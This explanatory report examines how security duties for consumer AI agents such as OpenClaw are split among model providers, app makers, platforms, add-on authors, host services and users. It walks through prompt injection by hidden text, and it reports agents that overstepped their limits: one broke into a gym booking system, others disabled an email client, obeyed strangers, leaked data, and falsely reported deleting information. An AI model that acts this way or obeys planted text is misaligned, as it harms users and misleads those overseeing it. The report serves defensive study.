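# Who Is Responsible for Securing Consumer AI Agents

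## What is a consumer AI agent, and who has a hand in its security?

A consumer AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions for a private individual on that person's devices or accounts. It can answer the person's mail, fill in web forms, run programs on a laptop and pay for things. A plain chatbot only returns text for the person to act on.

"Agent" has no settled technical meaning. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an association of large AI developers, gives a working description of an agent as a system that uses external tools to carry out goal-directed tasks for a user. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes that the user sets a goal while the software chooses the means, working out the steps and revising them as new information comes in. This makes agents convenient,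 but it also creates much of the security problem. Someone who asks an agent to buy a headset does not choose the web pages it opens along the way, and probably never sees them.

Consumer agents vary widely in how much access and control users give them. In March 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority wrote in *Agentic AI and consumers* that the agents consumers encountered at the time mostly did narrow jobs, such as searching for and comparing products, and asked for confirmation before acting. The open-source program OpenClaw is near the opposite end of the range, with wide access to the user's computer.

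### How many people use one

Estimates of how many people use AI agents depend heavily on how the question is worded. The closest to a direct count is a survey of 7,675 people by Channel V Media, a public relations agency. It found that 8% of US adults use agentic AI, which would be roughly 20 million people (Rijo, *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them*, 2026). Chatbots are far more common: *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey from February, found that about half of US adults use them (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026).

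*As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* (2026), by the consultancy EY, reports higher figures for agents. Of the more than 18,000 people it covers in 23 markets, 16% said that in the past six months they had used AI that acted for them without human intervention, and 10% said they had used agents to buy products. But EY's examples of such AI include self-driving taxis, and some people who reported automatic shopping cart refills may have meant an ordinary subscription. The 8% figure is probably more accurate for software like OpenClaw, though it covers only one country.

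Use of AI agents is growing, at least at work. The number of active users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, rose more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, according to the company's own usage data, reported in *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026). Codex is mainly a work tool, so this is only weak evidence of how fast consumer use is growing.

### OpenClaw, and one task from start to finish

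Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025 under the name Warelay. Steinberger renamed it several times, once after trademark complaints from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In February 2026, he announced that he was joining OpenAI, along with plans for a non-profit foundation to look after the project.

The program is free, and anyone may read or change its code. It runs on the user's own machine but contains no AI model, so the user connects it to an outside one, such as Claude, DeepSeek or one of OpenAI's GPT models. The user writes to the agent through WhatsApp, Telegram, Signal or another messaging service, so no special app is needed. To follow freeCodeCamp's tutorial *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*, readers need an access key for Anthropic's models, WhatsApp on a phone, a computer that stays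 on and some comfort with typed commands.

Suppose the user sends the agent a WhatsApp message asking for a headset at about $40. A program on the laptop, called the Gateway, receives the message. According to *Agent loop*, part of OpenClaw's technical documentation, the Gateway then assembles everything the model will need: standing instructions from OpenClaw, instructions from any installed extensions, background files and the conversation. It sends all this to the model as text.

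The model sends back text, which may include a plan (search, compare, order) and usually includes a tool call, a short structured request such as "open this address in the browser". The model cannot carry out the request itself. The Gateway checks that the request has the right form for the tool and then carries it out on the laptop. It checks only the form, so a payment of $900 would pass just as a payment of $40 would.

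The tool's output, in this case the text of a shopping page, goes to the model along with everything that came before. The model reads it and produces the next tool call, perhaps to open a product listing, and the Gateway runs that too. The cycle repeats until the model returns an answer for the user instead of another tool call. By default, OpenClaw allows a single attempt to run for up to 48 hours.

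To pay, the agent needs credentials, meaning the passwords, access keys, card details or logged-in browser sessions that prove to a service that a request comes from its customer. It also needs permissions, the settings that decide which files it may open, which programs it may run and which accounts it may use. OpenClaw's permissions can be very broad. According to its *Security trust model*, the assistant can run arbitrary commands, read and write files, reach the network and send messages to anyone on the channels it has access to. A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files, networks and programs the agent can reach. In OpenClaw, the user has to switch it on.

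Add-ons, which are third-party extensions that give the agent new instructions or tools, further widen its reach. OpenClaw calls its add-ons skills. A skill is basically a folder containing a text file that explains how to do a job, and sometimes code. Because the Gateway puts skill instructions into the model's prompt, installing a skill lets a stranger write part of the agent's instructions. Most skill authors presumably mean well, but Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that had passed screening at ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace.

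### How prompt injection works

In that cycle, the model receives OpenClaw's standing instructions, the skill, the user's request and the shopping page all as text. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content the agent will read so that it follows them as if they came from the user. The attacker can simply use white letters on a white background, which a person will not notice but a program reads like any other text. OpenClaw labels outside text as untrusted, but the labels are also text, and the model may ignore them.

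In an example from the Frontier Model Forum's brief, a stranger sends an email with hidden instructions to collect sensitive mail from the inbox and forward it. The user's email agent opens the message during its normal work and follows the instructions. The stranger doesn't need to steal a password because the agent is already logged in.

Keeping strangers away from the agent does not prevent prompt injection. OpenClaw's *Security* explains that, by default, most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code and do not process the message. But OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* warns that even when only the owner can message the agent, any web page, email, attachment or pasted text it reads can carry an attack. The developers advise users to assume that the model can be manipulated and to limit the damage in advance. They do not count prompt injection alone as a flaw in their program,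 and they close a security report without action if it shows no way around the program's policies, login checks or sandbox.

The harm from a successful attack depends on what the agent can do next. The Frontier Model Forum repeats a rule of thumb from security practitioners that the danger to private data rises sharply when one agent has access to that data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. Practitioners call this combination the "lethal trifecta". A shopping agent needs all three to do its job, because it holds a card number and a home address, reads pages that sellers wrote, and submits orders.

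Agents also go wrong without an attacker. In February 2026 Jack Luo, a computer science student, told reporters that his OpenClaw agent had made a profile for him on an experimental dating site and was screening possible matches. Luo had set it up to explore what it could do and join platforms for agents, but had never explicitly told it to make a dating profile or screen matches.

### The six parties

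Six kinds of party can cause or prevent such failures. With OpenClaw they are usually separate people and companies.

| Party | With OpenClaw | What it sees | What it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek or another | The text that goes to the model, planted instructions included | How readily the model obeys instructions in outside text |
| App maker | The OpenClaw project | Little of any one run, which happens on the user's machine | Which tools exist, which actions need approval, the default settings |
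| Platform vendor | The maker of the laptop's operating system or browser | Which files and connections a program opens, but not why | Which of them a program may open at all |
| Add-on author | Whoever wrote the skill | Often nothing after installation | The skill's instructions and code |
| Host service | The shop, the mail service, the bank | A visitor or a logged-in customer, who may or may not be recognizable as software | What its pages contain, and what a login or payment requires |
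| User | The laptop's owner | The request, the reply and sometimes the steps between | The choice of model and skills, the accounts and the money within reach |

The Frontier Model Forum's list of responsible parties is close to this one but omits the platform vendor. That is an odd omission for consumer agents, which run on a vendor's operating system and very often in a vendor's browser.

Reed and colleagues describe how knowledge is spread along such a chain. A model's developer knows its weaknesses but not how people will use it, while users know what they want from the software but may not know how it fails. Because no party has the complete picture, they argue, placing the whole burden on any one of them makes it responsible for things it neither knows about nor controls. Their paper is mostly about regulated businesses such as banks, but the argument seems even stronger for a private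 person, who has no compliance department to ask.

A company that builds an agent into its own browser or phone can hold several security roles at once. *Designing Loyalty*, a brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, lists Amazon, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Perplexity, Meta and Microsoft as companies that have put their own agents into browsers and apps since early 2025. Google, for example, trains the Gemini models and makes both the Chrome browser and the Android operating system. When it puts an agent into Chrome, it is the model provider, app maker and platform vendor. It can therefore observe the agent's activity at more than one of these levels, and it can make the browser ask the user before the agent pays, regardless of what the model has read.

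With OpenClaw, much of that work falls to the user. The Frontier Model Forum assigns sandboxing, limiting access and monitoring for odd behavior to "deployers", the companies that serve an agent to the public. No such company is involved when someone installs OpenClaw on a laptop. Users do the deployer's job themselves, often without knowing it exists, when they pick the model, grant access, choose skills and decide on sandboxing.

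### The $900 headset

The same purchase can also go wrong. Suppose the user has installed a third-party shopping skill and saved a debit card in the browser that the agent uses. The skill's instructions, which are careless but not malicious, are to complete whatever steps the seller requires. The agent finds a suitable headset on a large marketplace, in a listing by an outside seller. Invisible text in the listing states that orders need a refundable $900 import deposit and links to a payment page. The model treats the deposit as one of the seller's steps. It produces tool calls to open the link, enter the card details and submit the form, and the Gateway runs them. The bank approves the payment, and $900 leaves the account. The user gets a cheerful WhatsApp message about a headset.

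Each party had a moment when it could have stopped this. In order of time:

1. The add-on author could have written the skill so that the agent returns to the user whenever the total exceeds the price in the request.
2. The app maker could have built in a confirmation step for payments, in ordinary code between the tool call and its execution, where no text on a web page can talk the model out of it.
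3. The user could have kept the main debit card away from the agent, or given it a prepaid card with $50 on it.
4. The marketplace, a host service, could have removed invisible text when the seller posted the listing.
5. The model provider could have trained the model to disregard instructions in a product description, or run a filter over incoming text to catch them.
6. The platform vendor could have made the browser ask for a fingerprint or a password before it released the saved card details.
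7. The bank, also a host service, could have held a $900 payment to an unfamiliar payee until its customer confirmed it.

A sandbox that only blocked access to the user's files would have made no difference, because the agent needed just a browser and the card. Several of the other measures, such as requiring the user to approve every payment, make an agent less useful day to day. The Frontier Model Forum also notes that people may click through approval requests without reading them.

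While the agent was working, only the Gateway on the laptop and the text sent to the model contained both the $40 and the $900. The bank received an amount and a payee, but nothing showing that its customer had asked for a cheap headset. To the marketplace, the agent looked like any other shopper reading a listing. The skill's author was not present, and the user, who knew the right price, could learn about the wrong one only from the bank.

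## How do industry frameworks and technical standards divide the work?

Most proposals for dividing the security work around AI agents borrow from cloud computing, in which one company rents servers to another. The *Shared Responsibility Model* from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, makes Amazon responsible for security "of" the cloud, meaning the buildings, the hardware and the software that runs the service. Customers are responsible for security "in" the cloud, meaning whatever they put there.

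The division of responsibility depends on the product. A customer who rents a bare virtual server has to update its operating system and set up its firewall. With Amazon's storage service, S3, Amazon also runs the operating system, and the customer is responsible only for managing the data, choosing the encryption options and deciding who may read the data.

A document like this is called a shared responsibility framework. It assigns each part of a system's security to a named kind of party, but it cannot make that party do the work. In 2019 an intruder took the data of 106 million people from Capital One, a US bank that used AWS. According to the security company Alert Logic, the intruder reportedly got in through a firewall that the bank had misconfigured. Amazon said AWS "was not compromised in any way and functioned as designed". Under the framework, Amazon was right. But the people whose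 data was taken had no role in the framework and no way to check the bank's firewall.

The cloud analogy also fits agents imperfectly. Pik (2026), in *Anthropic's Shared Responsibility Security Model for AI Agents, Explained*, points out that a rented server does not remember yesterday's instructions or decide on its own to call an outside service, as an agent can.

### The Coalition for Secure AI's framework

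Microsoft adapted the cloud model to AI with three layers: the platform that runs the model, the application around it and the way people use it. Whoever performs a task is generally responsible for securing it. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) extends the three layers to five. CoSAI is the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group under the standards body OASIS, and its governing board approved the document on May 26, 2026. The layers are:

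- **Business and usage:** the organization's rules for using AI, and the laws that apply to it
- **Information:** the data that the system can reach
- **Application:** the software around the model, including agents and their plugins
- **Platform:** the services and computers that run the model
- **Model provider:** the training and supply of the model

Eight kinds of parties work on these layers: model providers, companies that serve models to others, cloud platforms (such as Microsoft's Azure), makers of agent frameworks, application developers, data providers, governance staff and users. The list does not include companies that make phone operating systems or browsers, or add-on developers.

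The central rule is that each component has exactly one accountable party. In this kind of scheme, the accountable party answers for the result, while a "responsible" party does the work. CoSAI illustrates the rule with a prompt injection attack on a company's customer service chatbot, which exposes personal data from a connected database. Four parties are accountable, each for something different:

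- The model provider answers for how easily the model falls for injected instructions, and for documenting its known weaknesses.
- The cloud platform answers for protections in the infrastructure, such as keeping one customer's processes apart from another's, which limit how far the damage spreads.
- The application developer answers for filtering inputs and for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the personal data.
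- The organization that deployed the chatbot answers for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot may reach and having a plan for incidents.

This helps the engineers who have to repair the system, because they can check a list of controls instead of arguing about fault. It helps the people whose data leaked much less, because they now have four accountable parties and CoSAI explicitly leaves liability and other consequences to law and contracts.

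The one-party rule also does not hold for the most independent agents. CoSAI grades autonomy from level 0, where the software only provides information, to level 5, where it makes decisions across many domains and people review them afterwards. At levels 0 and 1, the user or organization is accountable for what the agent does. At levels 2 and 3, where a person approves plans or watches the agent work, the application developer is accountable. At levels 4 and 5, the developer and the maker of the agent framework share accountability.

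The agent that paid $900 for a headset was probably at level 4, since it went from one WhatsApp message to a payment without asking. OpenClaw is both the framework and the application, so on this scale its makers would be responsible for the payment. But a different table in the same document assigns responsibility based on who runs the software. If a company hosts the whole application, the app developer is responsible for the documents the model retrieves. If customers run everything themselves, they are responsible for those documents and nearly everything else except the model's built-in safety instructions. OpenClaw on a laptop is closer to the self-run case, so the user would be responsible for the invisible text in the shopping listing. The autonomy scale and the hosting table therefore assign responsibility for the same purchase to different parties.

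### The Frontier Model Forum and Anthropic

The Frontier Model Forum's June brief names five kinds of actor (developers, deployers, providers of tools and harnesses, third parties such as merchants, and users) and recommends that security guidance for each cover only the layers that actor controls. A harness is the software that runs the model in a loop and passes along its tool calls, as the Gateway does in OpenClaw. The brief has no rule about a single accountable party.

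The brief gives users a larger role than CoSAI's framework does. Users decide what the agent is for, and the brief warns that the potential damage grows with the permissions they grant. It also stresses the importance of teaching users to manage agents safely, but doesn't say who should do it.

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a post from April 2026, divides an agent into four parts: the model, the harness, the tools and the environment (where the agent runs and what it can reach there). In Anthropic's example, an agent files the receipts from a business trip. The model reads the receipts, and the expense software is a tool. The harness might contain a rule to flag anything over $100.

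A month earlier, Anthropic (2026) had set out the same four layers in a letter to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Anthropic argued that most security testing focuses on the model, although the harness and the environment determine how much damage a mistake can do.

That argument is convenient for a company that sells models, but the headset case supports it, since the missing confirmation step belongs in the harness. The letter's advice on tools fits even better: an agent that makes payments may not need to be able to pay everyone. Anthropic concedes that technical standards support such fine-grained limits unevenly.

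Neither Anthropic text assigns an owner to each part, but Pik presents the division as a responsibility model in which the model provider owns the model and the deploying organization owns the other three layers. Pik co-founded Backslash, which sells security products for those three layers. Pik's reading also doesn't fit Anthropic's own products. In Claude Cowork, its agent for office tasks, Anthropic supplies both the harness and the model.

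| | CoSAI | Frontier Model Forum | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it divides | The system, into five layers, with eight kinds of party | The work, among five kinds of actor | The agent, into four parts |
| Who owns a part | One accountable party, except at high autonomy | Whoever controls the layer, often several parties | Not specified |
| Who limits the agent's access | The application developer builds the limits and the organization sets the data rules | Mainly the deployer | Deployers, and customers through their choice of tools, data and permissions |
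| What users do | Follow policies, report problems, limit the data they enter | Choose the tasks and grant or revoke permissions | Choose tools and permissions, review plans, step in |
| Maker of the operating system or browser | No role | No role | No role, though the device is part of the environment |
| Who pays after a failure | Left to law and contracts | Not covered | Not covered |

All three agree that a better model will not be enough and that controls outside it have to limit the damage. Their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent endorsements, because the Frontier Model Forum cites Anthropic's letter and closely repeats parts of it.

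### Who does the organization's job at home?

In CoSAI's description, users only have to follow usage policies, report problems they notice and limit the data they enter, and they rely on developers and providers for security controls. But its tables put "End User/Organization" in a single column and make that combined party accountable for usage policies, user training and access management. The same party is also responsible for carrying out much of the work on the application's safety systems. A company can divide these duties between its employees and its security department, but someone running OpenClaw on a laptop has to take on both roles.

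The plans for emergencies have the same problem. CoSAI requires that a person be able to intervene immediately in any autonomous agent. In its example, operations staff redirect an agent that is approaching a limit, an "Incident Commander" halts one that has broken a safety rule, and a senior executive orders an emergency shutdown. At home, the user has all three roles and may be asleep when the agent needs to be redirected or stopped.

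None of the frameworks specifies who should replace the missing organization. Its role combines several jobs that different parties could do.

Only the user can decide which accounts and how much money the agent can access. The app maker is better placed to provide safe default settings, a stop button and a readable log, because it can build them once for everybody. The platform vendor can back these up by limiting access to files and saved cards in ways the agent's software cannot change. If a company hosts the agent, it is the deployer and is responsible for sandboxing and monitoring.

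Incident response is the hardest job to assign. A security department would notice that several employees' agents had paid the same fake import deposit, but a household sees only its own case. The OpenClaw project sees little of what happens in any run. The model provider might see the same planted text arrive from many users, and Anthropic does monitor traffic to its models to block real attacks. The model provider could therefore plausibly provide early warnings for agents like OpenClaw, although it cannot recover anyone's $900 deposit.

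Companies can also demand proof from an agent's supplier. CoSAI's list of what they should get includes documents on how the agent behaves and how to override it, and an outside audit report. Consumers lack the bargaining power to demand these. Technical standards could partly make up for this, because anyone with the right skills can test whether a product follows a published rule.

### The Model Context Protocol

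The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. Anthropic released it in November 2024 and donated it about a year later to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. The current version dates from July 28, 2026. Developers download its main software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement.

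Suppose a shop runs an MCP server, a program through which agents can search its catalogue and place orders. The user's agent app is then the MCP client. Under the authorization rules, they connect roughly like this:

1. The app sends a request without credentials. The server refuses it and replies with directions to an authorization server, which handles logins, and usually a list of the permissions the request needs.
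2. The app opens a browser page where the user logs in and approves the permissions.
3. The authorization server returns a one-time code and, if it follows the recommendation, its own identity. The app must compare this identity with the one it recorded earlier and stop if they differ.
4. The app exchanges the code for an access token, a digital pass that works only at the shop's server.
5. The shop's server checks that the token is meant for it, and must reject any other.

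The identity check in step 3 is new in the July version. It prevents an attacker from tricking an app into confusing one authorization server with another. The same version also prohibits apps from reusing one authorization server's credentials with another server.

These rules let a tester check whether the app maker and whoever runs the server have met some of their duties. For example, a tester can send the shop's server a token meant for another service and see whether the server rejects it. But the Model Context Protocol only says that apps "should" request as few permissions as possible, and what counts as necessary is open to argument.

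The authorization system is also optional. Servers that run on the user's own machine and exchange text directly with the app are supposed to skip it and take their credentials from the machine's settings. This is a significant gap for consumers, since an agent on a laptop may well use add-ons on the same laptop. The Frontier Model Forum warns that security depends on how carefully developers implement such controls, not just on the protocol.

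The rules wouldn't have prevented the $900 payment. The agent paid through a browser with a saved card, so MCP was not involved. Even if the shop had used MCP, a permission to place orders would probably have covered $900 as well as $40. Another feature of the July version could have helped, though, because it lets a server respond to a request by asking for more input, such as a confirmation. The app then repeats the request with the answer attached. Supabase, a database company, plans to use this to have users confirm the cost of a new project before it is created. A shop could do the same with the total price, if the app puts the question to the user and not to the model.

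Anthropic argues that foundations like this one produce credible standards much faster than traditional bodies. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) confirms the speed, announcing a rollout across the company's products on the day of the release. But this approach also means that a company with duties under the rules wrote the first version of them.

### Agent identity

MCP covers agents that connect through a dedicated interface, but many agents use the ordinary website, where they look like any other customer. An agent identity standard would let a shop or bank recognize that a visitor is software, find out whose it is and, ideally, learn what the user has authorized it to do.

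The common login standards were not designed for AI agents. The Frontier Model Forum explains that their designers assumed that programs behave predictably and that each login belongs to a single person or fixed machine. An agent acts for a person but chooses its own steps, and it may hand part of the job to another agent. In June 2026 the Forum still listed identity as an open problem.

The OpenID Foundation, a non-profit that maintains widely used login standards, has a group on identity management for AI. The group's threat modeling team contributed the foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026). In March, a NIST center was preparing a concept paper on agent identity and authorization. Payment companies have their own protocols for purchases.

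MCP already lets an app identify itself with a web address, where the authorization server finds a description of the app. The shop can use this to identify the app calling it, but not to check whether the user wanted a $900 order.

A finished standard would make it possible to check whether an app maker is meeting its duty to have its agents identify themselves honestly. The host service could also no longer claim that it couldn't tell an agent from a shopper. Anthropic supports identification but warns that if companies that sit between agents and websites use it to block agents or charge them by default, honest developers will lose out and others will hide what their agents are. Anthropic has an obvious interest, because its agents need access to the web, but the incentive to hide is real, and any standard that relies on voluntary disclosure will have to deal with it.

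### The OWASP list and NIST's work

OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common software flaws, published a "Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026" in December 2025. Its entries include insecure communication between agents and failures that cascade from one agent to the next, as Pik notes. The list gives developers and testers common names for what can go wrong. App makers can use it as a checklist, but it is not a specification, so a product cannot pass or fail it the way a server can fail MCP's token check.

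NIST could eventually go further. Its standards are mostly voluntary, but companies and regulators often build on them. A January 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026) requested comments on agent security by March 9, to inform NIST's evaluations and possible technical guidelines. Pik reports 932 comments, while Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, count just over 80 substantive ones.

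NIST staff then published *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), which reports wide agreement that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting to agents. Commenters wanted the government to offer practical guidance, help companies share information and promote standards. Neither the request nor the summary contains a requirement, so they do not yet provide a way to check whether any party has met its duty.

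Anthropic's letter identifies a gap that new guidance would have to fill, which is that an agent can do harm while working normally and within its permissions. NIST's existing documents on AI security and incidents mostly assume an attacker or deliberate misuse. All seven sample incidents in its incident response guide begin with "an attacker". In one of the letter's examples, an agent without email access gets a message out by editing the description of a calendar invitation. The user had granted access to the calendar, so nothing in NIST's definition of an incident clearly applies. Jack Luo's unrequested dating profile is a similar case.

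## What can model providers and app makers prevent?

Model providers can make an agent less likely to follow planted instructions, and app makers can limit the damage when it follows them anyway. Most provider defenses are probabilistic, so they usually work, but nobody can predict which attack will get through. App makers can also write deterministic limits in ordinary code. If the code blocks every payment over $50, it blocks the $900 import deposit no matter what text the model was given.

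### Training the model

Some developers give their models further training to treat security as a priority, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Part of this training is reinforcement learning, which rewards good behavior. For example, a developer could run a model through thousands of simulated shopping trips, plant instructions in some of the pages, and reward the runs in which the model ignores them. Some developers also teach their models an instruction hierarchy, which ranks sources of instructions in case they conflict. The app's standing instructions outrank text from a stranger's web page.

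Only the company that trains the model can do this, and every app that uses the model benefits. But the model still has to tell instructions from other text, and it will sometimes make mistakes.

Training also matters when there is no attacker. In August 2026 the technology site TechSpot described an earlier case in which an Australian man had asked OpenClaw to book a morning gym class. The agent found a flaw in the booking software that let it reserve slots months beyond the gym's limit. Then, unprompted, it hacked the system and jumped the queue. Blocking the booking site would have made the agent useless for this task, and a filter for planted instructions would not have helped because there were none.

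### Screening with classifiers

A classifier is a program that sorts text or other data into categories, in this case "attack" and "harmless". Developers train it on known prompt injections. It can check the shopping page before the model reads it, the tool call the model produces, or the model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes as it runs. App makers can screen pages and tool calls themselves, but they can't see the activations of a model that runs on a provider's servers.

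Anthropic measured how much such safeguards protect browser agents. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with the company's older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. Anthropic added the improved safeguards after the first preview of its own browser extension. Someone who connects the same model to OpenClaw may not get the same protection.

Classifiers can miss attacks that differ from their training examples. They can also block harmless pages, which limits how strict a developer can make them. Some developers therefore add narrower checks, such as one that stops an agent from automatically opening web addresses that aren't already publicly indexed. This blocks a common way of stealing private data.

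### How often attacks get through

The most detailed figures are for Anthropic's Claude models. VentureBeat reported results from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (a system card is the technical report published with a model). Two articles from The Decoder cover other versions. *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covers a later 2026 model, and *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives older results for comparison. Some of the tests come from Gray Swan, an outside security company.

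| Model | Agent or test | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Browser agent | 100 per environment, by an attacker who could adapt | 8.0%, or 1.4% with improved safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan test with very strong attacks | 1, 10 and 100 | 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding agent in a restricted environment | 200 | 0% without safeguards |
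| Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent that operates a graphical screen | 1 and 200 | 17.8% and 78.6% without safeguards; 57.1% at 200 with them |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent | 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan general test | 15 | 2.0% (Opus 4.8: 5.5%) |

These rates are not directly comparable because the tests and counting methods differ. The first row gives a share of all attacks, while the rates for repeated attempts give the chance that at least one succeeds. The last row is the fairest measure of progress because it compares Opus 5 with its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on the same test. Anthropic also reports that Opus 5's largest improvement across its agent safety tests was in resisting prompt injection.

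Opus 4.6 had no failures as a coding agent, but when it operated a screen, it failed most of the time under repeated attack. The protection that a provider trains into a model therefore depends heavily on what the app maker builds with it.

Testing a model against a fixed list of attacks makes it look safer than it is, because a real attacker can keep rewriting the text until something works. Anthropic accounted for this in the Opus 4.5 browser test. For the other tests, the number of attempts is the best guide to how hard the attacker tried.

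Opus 5 failed in none of the 129 scenarios, which is a very good result, but 129 are too few to rule out a low failure rate. A model that failed in 1% of such scenarios would still have about a 27% chance of passing them all.

### Why a low rate still matters

If each attack independently has the same small chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attacks succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Opus 5's 2.0% over 15 attempts then implies a *p* of about 0.13%. If an agent met one such attack a week, the chance of at least one success in a year would be about 7%, and if it met one a day, about 39%.

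Those figures are probably too high for a typical user. They treat attacks as independent, but a model that resists one version of a trick will often resist the next. In the Gray Swan test of Opus 4.5, the first attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, that rate would imply a 99% chance of success within 100 attempts, but the measured figure was 63%. Ordinary scammers may also write weaker attacks than professional testers.

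The expected total across all users is harder to dismiss, because calculating it doesn't require assuming that attacks succeed or fail independently. If each of the roughly 20 million US adults who use agentic AI encountered one attack a year, a success rate of 0.13% would produce about 27,000 successful attacks. An attacker needs only a few of these to make money, and planting the same text on another page costs almost nothing.

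### Separating commands from content

Some designs stop planted text from becoming a command at all. The Frontier Model Forum describes one called CaMeL, which turns the user's request into a small program and keeps track of where every piece of data came from. For the headset, it might work like this:

1. The system turns the user's message into a program that searches for headsets, picks one and pays no more than about $40.
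2. A special interpreter runs the program. It labels everything from the shopping page as data from an outside source.
3. Before the payment, the interpreter checks the rules. If a rule forbids outside data from changing the payee or the spending limit, the $900 payment fails.

The guarantee comes from the interpreter's code, so it holds even if the model would have treated the listing as true. An app maker can build this around a model without retraining it. But someone has to write the rules correctly.

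The design works less well when the user wants the agent to follow instructions in what it reads, as in "do whatever the school's email asks". It also doesn't ensure that outside information is true. A seller can still describe a broken headset as new, and the program will treat that description as legitimate product data.

Developers can instead mark outside text, as OpenClaw does. That is much easier to add, but the model may ignore the marking.

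### Least privilege and sandboxes

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access it needs for a task. For an email agent, the Frontier Model Forum suggests letting it read mail only from trusted senders, open only part of the inbox, or send only to approved recipients. Any one of these limits weakens the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and outside communication. Some developers also offer a "logged out" mode, in which the agent browses without the user's credentials.

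*OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* (Rudolph, 2026), the announcement of the program's largest update, describes a narrow agent that watches one inbox for emails from the children's school and reports anything important on Telegram. If the software limited the agent to those two jobs, a planted instruction could do little more than produce a misleading Telegram message. But by default, OpenClaw lets agents with the messaging tool write to other conversations and on other messaging services, so the user has to restrict this.

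App makers can also keep credentials away from the agent. OpenClaw has a feature called the secret egress proxy that gives commands run by the agent a placeholder instead of the real access key. A separate program swaps in the real key just before the request leaves the laptop, and only if the destination is on that key's list of approved sites. An agent that obeys an attacker can then give away only a useless placeholder. The feature is off by default and doesn't work inside the sandbox. It also can't prevent misuse at an approved site, so an agent could still place a bad order at a shop on the list.

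A sandbox limits access more broadly. OpenClaw's standard sandbox uses Docker or Podman, common tools for isolating programs. According to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, it has no network connection, can't change the system files it runs on and has no administrator rights. A planted command to search the laptop for passwords and send them away would probably fail there. But the agent needs a network connection to shop, so the user has to restore some access. Operating systems also set permissions that the app maker doesn't control.

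Deciding how much access a task needs is harder. How to grant permissions for a single task and revoke them right afterwards is an open research question, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Revoking permissions after each task is awkward for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day, and these jobs are a large part of why people want agents.

### Confirmation, logs and undo

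An app maker can have the software pause and ask the user to confirm before a payment, a deletion or another step that is hard to reverse. To protect against prompt injection, the confirmation message for a payment should show the payee and amount from the tool call itself, because an attacker who controls the model may also control any message the model writes. Users may still approve the step without reading the message. The Frontier Model Forum adds that checking every output becomes impractical when several agents work in parallel.

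A user's approval can also become outdated if an automated task later starts to do something else. TechSpot notes that in OpenClaw 2.0, one-time approvals expire when an automation's behavior changes.

The harness is a good place to keep a log because every action passes through it. A log does not stop the first bad payment, but it can help the user find the cause before a second one. It should record what the tools did, not only what the agent reported. Logs also create a risk because session transcripts can contain pasted secrets and the contents of files, according to OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs*. OpenClaw automatically removes secrets it recognizes from its logs and transcripts.

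Undo works best for things on the user's own machine. An app maker can keep earlier versions of files or delay outgoing mail for a minute, but it can't recover money that has reached a fraudster. It also has to consider the agent's saved notes, where planted instructions can remain and influence later tasks even after the damaged files are restored.

### Agents of Chaos

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week study in February 2026 in which twenty AI researchers tested six OpenClaw agents that had very few of these limits. The researchers acted sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers. Four agents used Kimi K2.5, a model that anyone can download, and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

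Each agent had its own virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from the researchers' computers. The agents used email and the chat service Discord, where their owners and other people could write to them. They could run any command, use any available tool and rewrite their own instructions.

In one case, a conflict arose over keeping information confidential. The agent had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its email client without reliably checking whether the sensitive information was gone. In other cases, agents followed instructions from people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information or mistook an impostor for their owner. Some also reported deleting confidential information that was still accessible.

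The agents resisted some attacks, such as a request to help forge emails, which one agent refused. Shapira and colleagues chose eleven cases of failure to illustrate what can go wrong, so the study doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would see such failures. It does show that a sandbox is not enough. The virtual machines protected the researchers' own computers, but the agents could still misuse the email accounts and files inside the sandbox.

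The study leaves open whether the owner, the developer of the agent framework or the model provider should be responsible for such failures. All three contributed when the agent disabled its own email client. The owner had given the agent unrestricted access, the framework let it disable the client without asking, and the model took a drastic step to solve a small problem. The easiest fixes would probably have been a deletion tool and a confirmation step, both of which the framework's developers could supply. They could also have the software check a sender's account instead of letting the model rely on a display name. It is harder to see what they could do about a model's disproportionate responses, which are mostly a matter of training.

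### OpenClaw 2.0 and its defaults

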